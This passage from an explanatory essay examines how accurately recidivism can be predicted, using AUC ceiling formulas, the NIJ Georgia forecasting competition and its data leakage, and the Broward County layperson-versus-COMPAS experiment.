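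The improvement also has to be real. The model must predict outcomes for people it was not trained on. The people and the outcome must be the same as before, because changing either can change the AUC. In the earlier bail example, it fell from 0.70 to 0.65 only because judges detained most of the high-risk defendants. The gain must be larger than sampling error could produce. Each input must also have been available on the day of the prediction. Using later information is called leakage, and it can be hard to spot. For instance, a database field for "current supervision status" might have been updated after an arrest, so a model using it would appear to predict the arrest when the field already reflected it.

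Failed attempts to improve accuracy are stronger evidence of a ceiling when the attempts are more varied. If fifty teams use the same criminal records and all stop at 0.72, that is good evidence of a limit on predictions from those records, but almost no evidence about what employment data could add. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from the forecasting competition that Lundberg and colleagues followed up, in which every model scored poorly on all six outcomes. It argues that the scores support the conclusion that predictions from the data usually available are very likely to be poor, but not that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, because larger datasets and more informative inputs might allow better predictions.

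### The best possible AUC for a known spread of risk

If we knew each person's risk of reoffending given a set of inputs, we could calculate the highest AUC possible with those inputs. The best score ranks people by risk, because when only one of two people reoffends, it is more likely to be the one at higher risk.

Pick two people at random, one with risk a and the other with a lower risk b. The ranking is right if only the first reoffends, which has probability a(1 − b). It is wrong if only the second does, which has probability b(1 − a). If both reoffend or neither does, the pair doesn't count towards the AUC. The chance of being right exceeds the chance of being wrong by

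a(1 − b) − b(1 − a) = a − b

which is just the gap between the two risks. Averaged over all possible pairs, this is D, the average gap in risk between two randomly chosen people. The chances of being right and wrong also have a known sum, because together they are the chance that exactly one of two random people reoffends. That is 2m(1 − m), where m is the base rate.

With the sum and the difference known, the chance of being right is half of 2m(1 − m) + D. (Two people with equal risks have a gap of zero and count half each way, as the AUC requires.) Dividing by the sum gives the share of countable pairs that the ranking gets right:

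AUC = 1/2 + D / (4m(1 − m))

If everyone has the same risk, D is zero and the best AUC is 0.5. If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, D, the average difference in risk between two random people, is 1/3 and the base rate is 1/2, so the best AUC is 1/2 + 1/3, or about 0.83. In that case, even a score that gave everyone's exact risk would wrongly rank about one in six pairs made up of a person who reoffends and a person who doesn't.

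Medical statisticians have known this limit for decades. Cook (2007), in *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction*, credits George Diamond with the figure of 0.83, and Mitchell Gail and Ruth Pfeiffer with showing that the limit varies with the spread of risk. The formula is close to one in Wu and Lee (2014), *Alternative Performance Measures for Prediction Models*. They use the Gini index, a measure of inequality from economics, to compare how well a model separates people with how well an error-free model would. The Gini index equals 2 × AUC − 1, so a model with an AUC of 0.70 achieves 40% of the separation that perfect foresight would give. Stern (2021), in *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction*, uses calculus to derive the limit for evenly spread risks, and his result agrees with the formula here.

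Simulations also give consistent results. In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, van Dalen (2026) assigned a risk to each of 100,000 simulated people, randomly determined who had a medical event according to those risks, and measured the AUC of a score equal to each person's true risk. The table shows some of the results, with the average gap that the formula implies.

| Spread of true risk | Base rate | Average gap between two people | AUC of a fully correct score |
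|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve centred on 50% | 50% | 17 points | 0.67 |
| Even, from 0 to 50% | 25% | 17 points | 0.72 |
| Even, from 0 to 100% | 50% | 33 points | 0.83 |
| Clustered near 0 and 100% | 50% | 43 points | 0.93 |

The first two rows have the same average gap but different AUCs, because a given gap raises the AUC more when the outcome is rarer. In a more extreme example from Stern, the best AUC is 0.507 if risks are spread evenly between 49% and 51%, but 0.668 if they are spread evenly between 0% and 2%, an equally wide range.

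For recidivism, the formula is most useful in reverse, to convert an AUC into the average gap between the risks of two randomly chosen people. At a base rate of 45%, 4m(1 − m) is 0.99, so an AUC of 0.70 means an average gap of 0.20 × 0.99, or about 20 percentage points. Risks spread evenly between 15% and 75% would produce that gap, as would a population in which half the people had a 25% risk and half had a 65% risk. The PSA's AUC of 0.63 in Pennington County, where 37.1% of defendants had a new arrest, corresponds to a gap of 12 points. For violent arrests in Broward County, with a base rate of 11%, an AUC of 0.70 would require a gap of only 8 points.

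At a base rate of 45%, an AUC of 0.90 requires an average gap in risk of 40 percentage points between two randomly chosen people. If a population were split evenly between two risk levels, those levels would have to be about 5% and 85%. A system can reach this AUC only if the facts available on the day of the prediction can divide people that sharply.

*Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models* (Stern, 2023) gives a shortcut that also covers the Brier score. For a perfectly calibrated model, the Brier score is exactly m(1 − m) − SD², and the AUC is approximately 1/2 + 0.28 × SD / (m(1 − m)), where m is the base rate and SD is the standard deviation of risk. At a base rate of 45%, an AUC of 0.70 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points and a Brier score of about 0.216, compared with 0.248 for predicting the base rate for everyone.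 The average predicted risk would be 52% among people who reoffend and 39% among those who do not.

The calculation takes the model's own predictions as the true risks, so it returns the model's own AUC and doesn't show that 0.70 is a ceiling. Better inputs would reveal differences within groups that now look uniform, and D would rise. Van Dalen's practical example leaves this out. He describes a disease whose risk is "normally distributed across the population" and concludes that a well-calibrated tool can reach an AUC of at most 0.67, and that tools with a higher AUC are less accurate. That is correct for one set of facts about the patients. But a blood test that distinguished between patients with the same score would spread the predicted risks more widely, and a tool that used it could exceed 0.67 and still be perfectly calibrated.

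### The identical-records test

To calculate a real ceiling with the formula, researchers need the true spread of risk for a given set of inputs. The most direct way to find it is to group people with identical inputs and use each group's reoffending rate as the best possible prediction for its members. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) call this method Table Lookup in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* and use it to judge economists' models of human behaviour.

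Suppose an instrument has two yes-or-no inputs, which divide people into four equal groups with reoffending rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The best yes-or-no forecast is "no" for the first two groups and "yes" for the others. It is right for 80%, 60%, 60% and 80% of them, or 70% overall. The best Brier score is the average of r(1 − r), where r is a group's reoffending rate, which is (0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.16) / 4 = 0.20. The reoffending rates assigned to two randomly chosen people differ by 25 percentage points on average, and the base rate is 50%, so the best AUC is 0.5 + 0.25 / (4 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75. A neural network with only these two inputs could do no better than a table of the four rates.

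We now add a third input that gives no information about the 20% and 80% groups but divides each of the middle groups in half. The 40% group splits into people at 10% and people at 70%, and the 60% group splits into people at 30% and people at 90%. The best forecast changes from "no" to "yes" for the people at 70%, and from "yes" to "no" for those at 30%.

| Inputs | Best accuracy | Best Brier score | Best AUC |
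|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 70% | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Three | 80% | 0.155 | 0.84 |

The people and their behaviour are the same in both rows. Before the third input was added, 0.75 was a true ceiling for the inputs in use, but it was not a limit on how predictable reoffending is.

Fudenberg and colleagues turn the test into a measure called completeness, which is a model's improvement on a naive forecast divided by the largest improvement possible with the same inputs. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.21 on the four groups. Predicting the base rate gives 0.25 and the ceiling is 0.20, so the model is 0.04 / 0.05 = 80% complete. A better algorithm could add little, and larger gains would require new inputs. Measured against the ceiling for three inputs, the same model is only 42% complete.

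A low completeness score means that a better rule exists for the inputs researchers already have. In Fudenberg and colleagues' data, the best model of how people try to produce random sequences was only 24% complete. Cumulative Prospect Theory, a model of how people value gambles, was 95% complete. Its predictions were often far off, but mostly because of variation that the inputs could not explain.

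#### Small groups make the ceiling look too high

The test needs many people with each record. When only a few people share a record, their reoffending rate partly reflects chance, and using their own outcomes to predict them makes the ceiling look higher than it is. In the extreme case, where every record is unique, each group is one person with a rate of 0 or 100%, and the calculated ceiling is perfect prediction.

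Suppose everyone has the same 50% risk of reoffending. The inputs then can't help predict who will reoffend, so the best possible accuracy is 50%, the best Brier score is 0.25 and the best AUC is 0.5. The table shows what researchers would find on average if they scored each group against its own reoffending rate.

| People in each group | Apparent best accuracy | Apparent best Brier score | Apparent best AUC |
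|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0.125 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 62% | 0.225 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 54% | 0.248 | 0.56 |
| Unlimited (the truth) | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With ten people per record, chance alone produces an apparent ceiling of 0.68, which is within the range of published AUCs. Groups in real validation samples are often this small. Even if each of the PSA's nine factors had only two values, there would be 512 possible records, and the 4,570 defendants in the Pennington County study would average about nine per record. The LSI-R has 54 items, each of which either counts against a person or does not, so it allows about 18 quadrillion records. People are not spread evenly over the possible records, and hundreds may share a common one, such as a first arrest with no history. The test works well only for people whose records are that common.

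Researchers usually correct this bias with held-out data, calculating each group's rate from some of the people and testing it on others. Fudenberg and colleagues split their data into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine. This method no longer understates the error, but it slightly overstates it. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017), an earlier version of their paper, explains that the expected error is the irreducible error plus the variance of the estimated group rates. In the 50% example, with ten people to estimate each rate, the Brier score averages 0.275 on held-out data and 0.225 on the group's own outcomes. The true value, 0.25, is halfway between them. When the two scores are close, the groups are large enough for the test. In the earlier paper's main dataset, which had only 128 possible records, the researchers estimated that held-out data overstated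 the error by 0.0014.

A simple method for the Brier score works with groups as small as two. It pairs people who have identical records and counts how often one reoffends and the other does not. In a group with reoffending rate r, the chance of such a mismatch is 2r(1 − r), which is twice the irreducible error, so half the share of mismatched pairs estimates the best Brier score. In the four-group example, 40% of pairs would be mismatched, which gives 0.20. In the 50% example, half would be, which gives the correct 0.25. The method leaves out people without a match, and those with rare records may be easier or harder to predict than the rest.

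#### Nearest neighbours

When too few people match exactly, researchers can compare each person with the most similar one. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in the 1960s that, with unlimited data, predicting each outcome by copying that of the nearest neighbour gives an error rate no more than twice the lowest possible. In the four-group example, copying would be wrong 40% of the time. The lowest possible error rate is therefore between 20% and 40%, which puts the accuracy ceiling between 60% and 80%, a range that includes the true ceiling of 70%.

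With limited data, even a person's nearest neighbour may have a different risk, and the test will count that difference as chance. If the two risks differ by 20 points, the estimated irreducible error rises by 0.02, which makes the ceiling look too low. Scoring small groups on their own outcomes has the opposite effect. The problem grows with the number of inputs, because close matches are harder to find when people must be similar in more ways. *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (2021), which compared many such methods on image and text data, found that all of them needed the data converted into a simpler form first. For one nearest-neighbour method, the number of cases required grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) calls estimating irreducible error "inherently difficult" and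 traces attempts at it back to 1975.

Anderson and Bjarnadottir (2024), in *As good as it gets?*, consider a model that is given every outcome in advance but must make identical predictions for people with identical inputs, and similar predictions for people with similar inputs. They estimate the ceiling from the error this model cannot avoid. For example, if two students have the same degree subject, grades and test scores, but one goes on to earn $90,000 and the other $50,000, the model must be wrong about at least one of them.

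On simulated and real data, the estimates were typically within 10% of the true model's performance. But the method comes with no guarantee, and it was designed for quantities such as earnings, so it would need to be adapted for a yes-or-no outcome such as rearrest. The user must also choose how similar two people have to be before the model must treat them alike. If the rule is too strict, hardly anyone counts as similar, and the model can fit every outcome perfectly, just as it can when every record is unique.

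### The remaining tests

Few instruments have records short enough, and samples large enough, for the identical-records test to settle the matter. Most of the evidence about recidivism therefore comes from five other tests:

1. **Keep the data and change the model.** If many different methods stop at about the same score, little learning error is probably left.
2. **Take inputs away, or ask laypeople to predict.** If accuracy barely falls, the missing inputs and expertise were adding little.
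3. **Add information that the systems did not have.** A clear gain shows that the old score was not a limit on reoffending itself.
4. **Check for errors in the recorded outcome.** Missed offences and mistaken arrests can hold down the score of even an ideal model.
5. **Allow for events after the prediction.** A lost job or a new relationship can change what someone does, and no assessor could have recorded it beforehand.

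## Keeping the data and changing the model: the 2021 US forecasting competition

The first of the five tests keeps the people, inputs and recorded outcome the same and changes only the prediction method. Any difference in Brier score then comes from learning error or from luck in the sample, so agreement among the best of many different methods suggests that little learning error is left. Every team could still be missing the same pattern, but that becomes less likely as the methods become more varied and the teams try harder.

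In 2021 the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research agency of the U.S. Department of Justice, ran a competition that was close to this test. It offered prizes for the best forecasts of which parolees in Georgia would be arrested again, and more than 70 teams took part.

### The Georgia data and the rules

*The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition's data and results. NIJ obtained the records of 25,835 people who left Georgia's prisons on parole between 2013 and 2015. The inputs included age, sex, race, area of residence, the offence that led to prison, time served, earlier arrests and convictions in Georgia, and the conditions of parole. NIJ counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them on a new felony or misdemeanor charge after supervision began.

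NIJ split the file at random and gave teams the outcomes for 70% of the people (18,028) to train their models. Teams then estimated the probability of arrest for each of the other 7,807, whose outcomes NIJ had withheld. All the forecasts therefore covered the same people, events and period, which is rarely true of the AUCs in published validation studies.

The competition had three rounds. In the first, teams forecast who would be arrested within a year of release. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ) then removed the people who had been arrested from the test set and asked for forecasts for the second year, and did the same for the third. It scored 57 entries in the first round, 55 in the second and 54 in the third, although its *Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Results* list 60 for the third. Teams could add outside data and use any method. NIJ ranked the entries by Brier score, separately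 for men and women, and gave further prizes to entries that were accurate and had similar false positive rates for Black and white parolees.

### Year-one scores

The first round is the cleanest test, for reasons given below. In its test set, 31.2% of the men were arrested in their first year. The table compares three simple rules with the winning entries for men. The share explained is how much lower, in percent, a forecast's Brier score is than the score from predicting the overall arrest rate for everyone.

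| Forecast for men, year one | Brier score | Share of variance explained | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 0.2500 | Less than zero | 0.50 |
| The overall arrest rate for everyone | 0.2148 | 0% | 0.50 |
| The arrest rate for the person's age group, race and sex | 0.2100 | 2% | 0.59 |
| Lowest-placed prizewinner | 0.1922 | 10.5% | 0.70 |
| Best entry | 0.1900 | 11.5% | 0.70 |

The best forecasts explained about 11% of the variance in outcomes. NIJ did not publish AUCs, but Stern's shortcut from the previous section gives an estimate. For the men's arrest rate, m(1 − m) is 0.312 × 0.688, or 0.2146. If the best entry was well calibrated, its predicted risks had a standard deviation of √(0.2146 − 0.1900), or about 16 percentage points, and its AUC was about 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.157 / 0.2146 = 0.70. By the ceiling formula, an AUC of 0.70 corresponds to an average gap of about 17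 points between the risks of two randomly chosen men. If the entry was poorly calibrated, its AUC would have been slightly higher. *Multi-Horizon Rearrest Prediction*, a personal project on the same data, reached an AUC of 0.70 for year one, which agrees with the estimate.

The results for women were similar. Of the women in the test set, 21.9% had an arrest in the first year, so forecasting that rate for all of them would score 0.171. The prizewinners scored between 0.1538 and 0.1555. The best of them explained 10% of the variance, with an implied AUC of about 0.71. (White and colleagues' paper has higher figures for women in year one, but those are averages of the men's and women's scores.)

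The best of the 57 entries, which could use any method, scored in the middle of the range that ordinary instruments reach. A simple rule based on age, race and sex had an AUC almost halfway between chance (0.50) and 0.70, although it explained only 2% of the variance.

#### How much of the ranking was luck?

Wheeler, who had entered the competition, measured how much the scores depended on which people were in the test set in *Variance of leaderboard metrics for competitions*. He fitted two models to the year-one data. One was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The other used boosted trees, which are many small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. On NIJ's split, the regression was slightly better, by 0.001 in Brier score and 0.002 in AUC.

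Wheeler then split the data at random 1,000 times and refitted both models each time. The Brier scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002, and the two models' scores had a correlation of about 0.9. The gap between two such models therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.002 × √(2 × 0.1), or 0.0009. All nine prizewinning scores for men were within 0.0022 of each other, and adjacent scores differed by at most 0.0007. When Wheeler simulated the contest among the four prizewinning small teams, the actual winner came first only 43% of the time, and the fourth-place team won 10% of the time.

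The fairness prizes also made the ranking a less reliable measure of accuracy. NIJ counted a false positive only when a team gave a risk of 50% or more to someone who was not arrested, so a team could avoid any fairness penalty by keeping all its forecasts below 50%. Wheeler's team did this, and he estimates that it raised their Brier scores by 0.001 to 0.002, about the gap between the first and last prizewinners.

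Prizewinners are a selected group, and the best nine of 57 entries would probably have similar scores even if there were no ceiling. Some entries did badly, such as the only student entry in the first round, which scored 0.389 for men, much worse than predicting a 50% chance of reoffending for everyone. But only the best entries matter for judging a ceiling. If one team had found a pattern that the others had missed, its score should have been clearly better than the rest, and no team's was.

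### Did the choice of method matter?

NIJ required the winners to explain how they made their forecasts. *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports* (White, Rief and colleagues, 2025) compares 25 of these reports. Seventeen teams used decision trees, ten used neural networks, seven used some form of regression and three used other classification methods. Many teams used more than one method, and 17 combined several models into a single forecast.

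White and colleagues concluded in the synthesis that no method was clearly best. Simple models did about as well as complex ones, and careful tuning made little difference. For men in year one, the best winning entry's Brier score was only 1.1% lower than the worst's. Circo and Wheeler (2025) tried many specifications for their own entry and also found, in *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model*, that very different models performed about equally well.

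The effort that went into the best year-one entry makes this more convincing. Lander and Wolfinger (2022, *Recidivism Forecasting with Multi-Target Ensembles*) combined many boosted trees and neural networks, typically training each model 50 to 100 times on different parts of the data and averaging the results. They also trained models on the outcomes for other years, in case these revealed useful combinations of inputs. They came first for both men and women, but by only 0.0007 and 0.0004.

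Equal scores can still hide learning error if the models disagree about individuals. A simple identity shows how much averaging their forecasts would help:

Brier score of the average = average of the two Brier scores − ¼ × average squared gap between the two forecasts

Suppose two models both score 0.190 but differ by 10 percentage points on every person. Their average would score 0.190 − ¼ × 0.01 = 0.1875, so each model must have had at least 0.0025 of learning error. If the models agreed on every person, averaging would gain nothing. Most of the winners had already averaged several models, so they had probably removed much of this error. NIJ holds the winning teams' forecasts and could average them all. If the result were no better than 0.190, that would strengthen the case for a ceiling on accuracy with these inputs.

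### Why outside data added so little

Seven of the winning teams added outside data, mostly census figures for the area where each parolee lived. One team also used measures of traffic, public transport, housing and access to food. According to the 2025 synthesis, the gains were too small to matter in practice.

To protect privacy, NIJ gave only each person's broad area, a combination of census zones that each had at least 100,000 residents. Statistics such as the unemployment rate and median income were therefore the same for everyone in an area. Adding them can't separate two people whose records were otherwise identical, because those records already listed the same area. The statistics cannot lower irreducible error, but at most could help a model learn the effect of each area from fewer cases. The competition's results therefore don't show that a parolee's neighbourhood is irrelevant.

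Walthers (2021), in *Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, left out external data, reasoning that there were so few areas that a good model could work out their effects without it. He thought outside data would be much more useful with hundreds of areas from across the country. Carroll, Carson and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Racial Bias in Recidivism Forecasting, Year 3 Male Parolees Report*, came to the same view after testing 28 area measures. They also noted that the file had no release dates, so teams could not match people to economic conditions when they left prison.

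NIJ also gave ages only in bands of about five years. Among men in the test set, 48% of those aged 18 to 22 had an arrest in the first year, compared with 37% of those aged 23 to 27. Risk probably also falls between 18 and 22, but the models had to treat those ages alike. Data on gang membership, one of the strongest predictors for men, were missing for every woman. Overall, 45% of people in the file had at least one missing value, according to *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (2022). The ceiling is therefore presumably lower for this public file than for the full records that Georgia's parole officers have.

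### Leakage in years two and three

In the later rounds the scores spread out, and the best teams seemed to do much better.

| Round, men only | Brier score of the overall rate | Prizewinners' Brier scores | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 0.2148 | 0.1922 to 0.1900 | 10.5% to 11.5% |
| Year two | 0.1879 | 0.1685 to 0.1542 | 10% to 18% |
| Year three | 0.1641 | 0.1534 to 0.1463 | 7% to 11% |

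The synthesis treats all the winning entries as practically equal, but that fits year one much better than year two, when the best entry explained nearly twice as much variance as the lowest-placed winner. This appears to refute a ceiling of about 11%. In the second round, teams also had data on what people had done under supervision, such as the share of days they had worked, how many jobs they had held per year, and how often they had taken and failed drug tests. A parole officer would know some of this after a year, and it could well improve a forecast.

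However, NIJ did not limit these variables to the first year. White and colleagues explain in their 2022 paper that each value was an average over the three years of supervision, and that NIJ used the same values in the second and third rounds. Teams were therefore forecasting arrests in year two using information that partly came from years two and three, a problem known as leakage. Even the length of a supervision record partly revealed the outcome, because an arrest can cut the record short.

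Suppose two men each find a job on the day of release and keep it. Police arrest one after 15 months, and his supervision record ends there. The other completes three years without an arrest. Both have worked 100% of their days, but the arrested man has held one job in 1.25 years, or 0.8 jobs per year, while the other has held one in three years, or 0.33 per year. A model can learn to associate steady work and few jobs per year with no arrest, although the two men behaved identically until the day of the arrest.

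Carroll and colleagues, a team from the software company SAS, found this pattern in the real data. Almost nobody whose share of days worked was more than three times their number of jobs per year had an arrest. The team did not find a full explanation, but suspected that some records covered five years or more. The arithmetic supports this. Someone who held J jobs in T years held J/T jobs per year. Their share of days worked cannot exceed 1, so if it is greater than 3J/T, T must be greater than 3J. Anyone in this group who held at least one job must therefore have had a record longer than three years, and someone arrested earlier would rarely have a record that long.

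This pattern and a similar one in the drug tests revealed the outcome for 1,726 people, 18.4% of the third-round training cases. The rules were wrong about only seven people. In the team's best model, the variables that captured the leak accounted for 72% of the influence on predictions, compared with 6% for age and 7% for prior arrests and convictions.

A calculation shows roughly how much this could help. Suppose that 20% of people are arrested in the third year. Forecasting 20% for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160. If a model could identify 18.4% of people who will have no arrest, but could not distinguish among the rest, it would give the first group a risk of zero and everyone else a risk of 20 / 81.6, or 24.5%. Its Brier score would be 0.816 × 0.245 × 0.755 = 0.151, which is 5.6% lower. That is about half the 11% reduction that the best entry for men achieved in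 year three, and nearly all of the reduction that the lowest-placed winner achieved.

The leak went beyond these 1,726 people. Walthers converted the percentages back into the original fractions. A positive drug-test rate of 0.048780, for example, is 2 out of 41, and someone who has taken 41 tests has probably been out of jail for a long time. He came second in year two and first for men in year three. Lander and Wolfinger found that boosted trees did far better than neural networks in the later rounds, and they thought this was because trees could work out hidden quantities such as the number of drug tests. Methods that had tied on clean data got different results once the data contained precise traces of the outcome.

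Some of the improvement in years two and three may be real, but no one can tell how much from these scores. The proper test would rebuild the supervision variables for each round from records made before the forecast, as both Walthers and the SAS team recommend. Until someone does this, the later results cannot show that parole officers could forecast better after a year, or that employment is as important as it appeared. In the synthesis, 88% of the teams that reported on year two put the share of days worked among their five most important variables. Based on such results, White and colleagues suggest that agencies reassess people during supervision, though they acknowledge that "leakiness" may have inflated the importance of some variables. Their suggestion may be good advice, but these data are weak evidence for it.

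The year-one test set contained no supervision variables, so its scores avoid the problem. Studies that use the same file to predict arrests over all three years, such as *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models*, need checking for it. Checking any real system means asking when staff last updated each field and whether an arrest would change it. Other warning signs are a group whose reoffending rate is near zero for no obvious reason, and one input that matters far more than the rest.

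### Other comparisons on the same data

The Georgia competition compared new models with each other, but not with instruments that courts already use. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) made both comparisons in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, using records from Broward County, Florida, and the state of Kentucky. They predicted six kinds of reoffending (any crime, violent, drug, property, felony and misdemeanor) within six months and within two years, which made 12 tasks. They counted a new charge as reoffending only if it led to a conviction.

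They tested "black-box" models, which are too complicated for a person to follow, against interpretable models, some of which fit in a table on one page. The black-box models were not significantly better on any of the 12 tasks. If complicated patterns in the records mattered much, a flexible model should have found some of them, so this result is further evidence that learning error is small in a well-fitted simple model.

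Wang and colleagues found that interpretable models generally predicted better than COMPAS in Florida and the PSA in Kentucky. This suggests that instruments already in use can have learning error that a simple model trained on local data would remove. But the comparison favoured the new models, because the researchers trained and tested them on data from the same place, with the same definition of reoffending. COMPAS and the PSA were built for use in many places, and the PSA predicts new arrests before trial, not convictions within two years.

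Models trained in one location also tended to predict less well in the other. An agency that borrows an instrument may therefore fall short of the ceiling for its own inputs, even if the instrument reached the ceiling where it was built. Wang and colleagues recommend training models locally and updating them over time. Arnold Ventures developed the PSA and helped fund the study, which makes the unfavourable result for the PSA more credible.

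An earlier comparison by Grant Duwe and KiDeuk Kim, cited in White and colleagues' synthesis, was slightly more favorable to machine learning. Newer algorithms predicted better than older ones, but the gap between the best and worst was small in all ten scenarios. In the competition itself, the SAS team compared four methods on part of the third-round training data. Logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.1481, random forests (averages of many decision trees) 0.1471, boosted trees 0.1461 and a group of neural networks 0.1444. The team attributed the differences to chance, although those data also contained the leak.

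#### Can machine learning reach 0.99?

*Machine learning for violence prediction*, a review by Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025), found 40 black-box models in 38 studies, with AUCs from 0.68 to 0.99. The models predicted different outcomes, from domestic violence to assaults on hospital wards, for different people. The review therefore does not compare methods on the same data, and its high AUCs do not refute the idea of a ceiling, though they may seem to. The reviewers also rated 31 of the 38 studies at high risk of bias.

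Many of the models were trained on too few violent incidents. A common rule is that such methods need more than 20 incidents for each input, but only six of the 40 models met it, and half had fewer than ten. A flexible model can then overfit, meaning that it learns chance patterns in its training data. Testing it on part of the original dataset should reveal this, but only if the researchers chose their inputs and settings without looking at that part. Only three studies tested a model on data from another place or time, and in one of those the researchers reported that the model did not transfer well.

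In six studies, the inputs may have been part of the outcome's definition, which would be another kind of leakage. An AUC of 0.99 would require almost everyone to have either a very high or a very low risk, so leakage or overfitting is the more likely explanation until someone repeats the result on new people.

Overfitting was a much smaller risk in the Georgia competition. About 5,400 people in the training set had an arrest in the first year. Even if all 54 columns of the file counted as inputs, there would be about 100 events per input, five times the recommended minimum.

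### Learning curves by sample size

A learning curve measures directly whether more cases would help, whereas a rule of thumb about events per input is only a crude guide. Researchers train the same model on samples of increasing size and test it each time on the same held-out people. If the score is still improving at the largest size, more cases would remove some of the model's learning error, but if it has levelled off, more cases of the same kind will do little.

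Suppose a model trained on Georgia's data produced these scores, which are invented:

| Training cases | Brier score on held-out people | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,250 | 0.198 | – |
| 4,500 | 0.194 | 0.004 |
| 9,000 | 0.192 | 0.002 |
| 18,000 | 0.191 | 0.001 |

For a simple model such as logistic regression, the error due to limited data is roughly inversely proportional to the number of cases. This gives B(n) = B∞ + k/n, where B(n) is the Brier score with n cases, B∞ is the score with unlimited cases and k is a constant. Each doubling of the cases halves the remaining gap, so the gap left equals the gain from the last doubling. Here that gain was 0.001, so unlimited data would lower the score to about 0.190. Flexible methods often improve more slowly as data are added. If the gap were instead inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, it would be about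 2.4 times the last gain, and the limit would be nearer 0.189.

The Georgia data are public, so anyone can run this analysis. It should include several methods, because a model that is too simple can stop improving with more data before it reaches the ceiling. A regression that only adds up points might flatten out early, while boosted trees kept improving. If regression, trees and neural networks all flattened out at about the same score, it would be hard to argue that much learning error remained. Each training-set size needs many random samples, because the chance variation that Wheeler measured is larger than the gains from adding data at the largest sizes.

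Even then, the result would apply only to arrests in one state and to the inputs that NIJ released. Every team used the same records to predict the same outcome, so their agreement cannot show how much of the unexplained 89% is chance and how much comes from the data.

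## Taking inputs away and asking laypeople instead: the Broward County experiments

The Georgia competition kept the inputs fixed and changed the model. Researchers can instead remove inputs and see whether accuracy falls. If a model predicts as well from two facts as from a hundred, the other 98 were redundant. A variant of this test asks laypeople to predict reoffending from a short description of each person. If they do as well as the risk assessment instrument, its longer list of inputs and its designers' expertise were adding little.

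A redundant input can still be related to reoffending. Suppose that half of a group of 1,000 people have few past arrests and a 30% risk of reoffending, and the other half have many past arrests and a 60% risk. In the lower-risk half 80% have a job, compared with 30% in the higher-risk half, but within each half people with and without jobs have the same risk. Across the whole group, 53% of people without a job reoffend, compared with 38% of those with one, so employment on its own helps predict reoffending. A model that already uses past arrests is no less accurate without it.

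Deleting recorded inputs can't show whether unrecorded ones would help. If nobody asked about housing, for example, the test can't show whether housing information would separate people with few arrests into higher and lower risks.

The test also requires researchers to train the same method on the same cases with and without the inputs in question. If they instead compare a new short model with an old long instrument, the two could tie just because the old one uses its inputs badly, so its learning error cancels out the benefit of the extra facts.

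### Four hundred laypeople against COMPAS

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), by Julia Dressel, a student at Dartmouth College, and Hany Farid, who taught computer science there. They drew 1,000 defendants at random from the 7,214 in the Broward County file that PropPublica had published.

They then recruited 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant read 50 short descriptions, and 20 people judged each defendant. The descriptions gave seven facts: age, sex, the current charge, whether it was a felony or a misdemeanor, and the numbers of earlier adult crimes, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanors. Participants answered yes or no to whether the person would commit another crime within two years. After each answer, they learned whether they were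 right and what their accuracy was so far. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, by Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, reports that participants earned $1 for finishing and another $5 if they were right more than 65% of the time.

Individual participants' accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%, with a mean of 62%, as Bansak (2018) shows from the same data in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* COMPAS was right for 65.2% of the 1,000 defendants. Dressel and Farid also took the majority vote of the 20 people who had judged each defendant, which was right 67% of the time. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) describes this as statistically the same as COMPAS. A second group also saw the defendants' race, and their majority vote was right 66.5% of the time.

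A crowd of 20 laypeople matched COMPAS in accuracy, while individual laypeople did slightly worse. Dressel and Farid described the individuals as "just barely" less accurate, but Holsinger and colleagues point out that the difference was statistically significant.

The crowd and COMPAS made the same forecast for 692 of the 1,000 defendants. When two yes-or-no forecasts differ, exactly one of them is right, so this figure and the two accuracy rates are enough to work out the full breakdown:

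| | COMPAS right | COMPAS wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd right | 507 | 163 | 670 |
| Crowd wrong | 145 | 185 | 330 |
| Total | 652 | 348 | 1,000 |

Where the two disagreed, the crowd was right 163 times out of 308, barely better than a coin toss. We'd expect this if most of the disagreements were about people whose risk was near 50%, because neither prediction is much better than the other for them. Both were wrong about 185 people, compared with about 115 if their mistakes had been unrelated, probably because they relied on similar facts. Some of those 185 people may have been unpredictable, but we can't tell from the table how many, because a forecaster with different facts might have got them right.

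### The two-input model

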